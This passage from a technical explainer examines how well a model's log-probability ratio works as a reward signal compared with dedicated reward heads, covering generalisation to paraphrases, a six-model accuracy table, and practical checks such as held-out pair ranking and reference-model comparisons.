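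Suppose the next token can be Yes (probability 0.4), Sure (0.3), No (0.2) or Never (0.1), and annotators prefer Yes to No. If the internal representations are fixed, a small training step raises the logit of Yes by η and lowers that of No by η. After normalization, the log-probability of Yes rises by 0.8η, that of No falls by 1.2η, and those of Sure and Never both fall by 0.2η. The log ratio is therefore the same for Sure and Never, although Sure means much the same as Yes. A dedicated head would raise the score of Sure if the representation of Sure were closer to that of Yes than to that of No.

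The paper proves that, with fixed representations and one-token responses, the log ratio's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50% throughout training. With longer responses, training can push a paraphrase's score in the wrong direction. In one experiment, models learned to prefer four handwritten expressions of agreement to four of disagreement. The log ratio and a dedicated reward head both ranked the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward head was still perfect, but the log ratio was right only about 2% of the time.

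The effect is smaller on ordinary preference data, and it reverses in some cases. These are average accuracies over six models.

| Training data | Test data | Dedicated head | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
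| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Removing the reference model did not close the gap, so the subtraction did not cause it. The dedicated heads also separated responses by wider margins, which can make reinforcement learning easier. These log ratios came from models trained on preferences, whereas an SFT readout comes from a model trained without rejected responses. The argument about wording still applies to the SFT readout, because SFT also raises the probability of particular tokens.

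### Checks before using a readout

Ranking held-out pairs is the simplest check. The prompts should not appear in the fine-tuning data, the responses should come from the model itself, and an answer checker or people should decide which response in each pair is better. The log ratio has to rank the pairs more accurately than the SFT model's raw log-probability, the reference model's log-probability, and the rules of always picking the longer or always picking the shorter response. With 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 53% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Repeating the test on paraphrased responses would show how much the score depends on wording.

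Editing an error into an answer tests the scores of single tokens. Li and colleagues showed one such edit, in which the wrong multiplier scored low. A proper test needs hundreds of these edits, along with harmless ones, such as replacing a word with an unusual synonym. Any unexpected word can lower a model's probability for the text, so the readout should penalize errors more than equally surprising synonyms. The wrong multiplier contradicted a number in the prompt, so the test should also include errors that don't.

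Comparing responses with the same number of tokens removes the length bias that comes from summing scores over tokens. Subtracting a uniform reference then does not change their ranking, so any improvement over raw log-probabilities must come from what the reference model has learned.

Recomputing the scores with a second reference, such as the base model instead of a halfway checkpoint, shows which conclusions depend on the choice of reference. In the example, switching to a uniform reference erased AB's lead over AA. If many pairs change order, a developer needs an independent reason to prefer one reference, such as its accuracy on the graded pairs.

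Comparisons between prompts can serve as a negative control. The readout omits a different constant for each prompt, so it need not rank responses to different prompts correctly. If it ranks them as well as it ranks responses to the same prompt, it is probably tracking something about the prompts, such as their difficulty. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average quality before calculating a correlation removes that effect.
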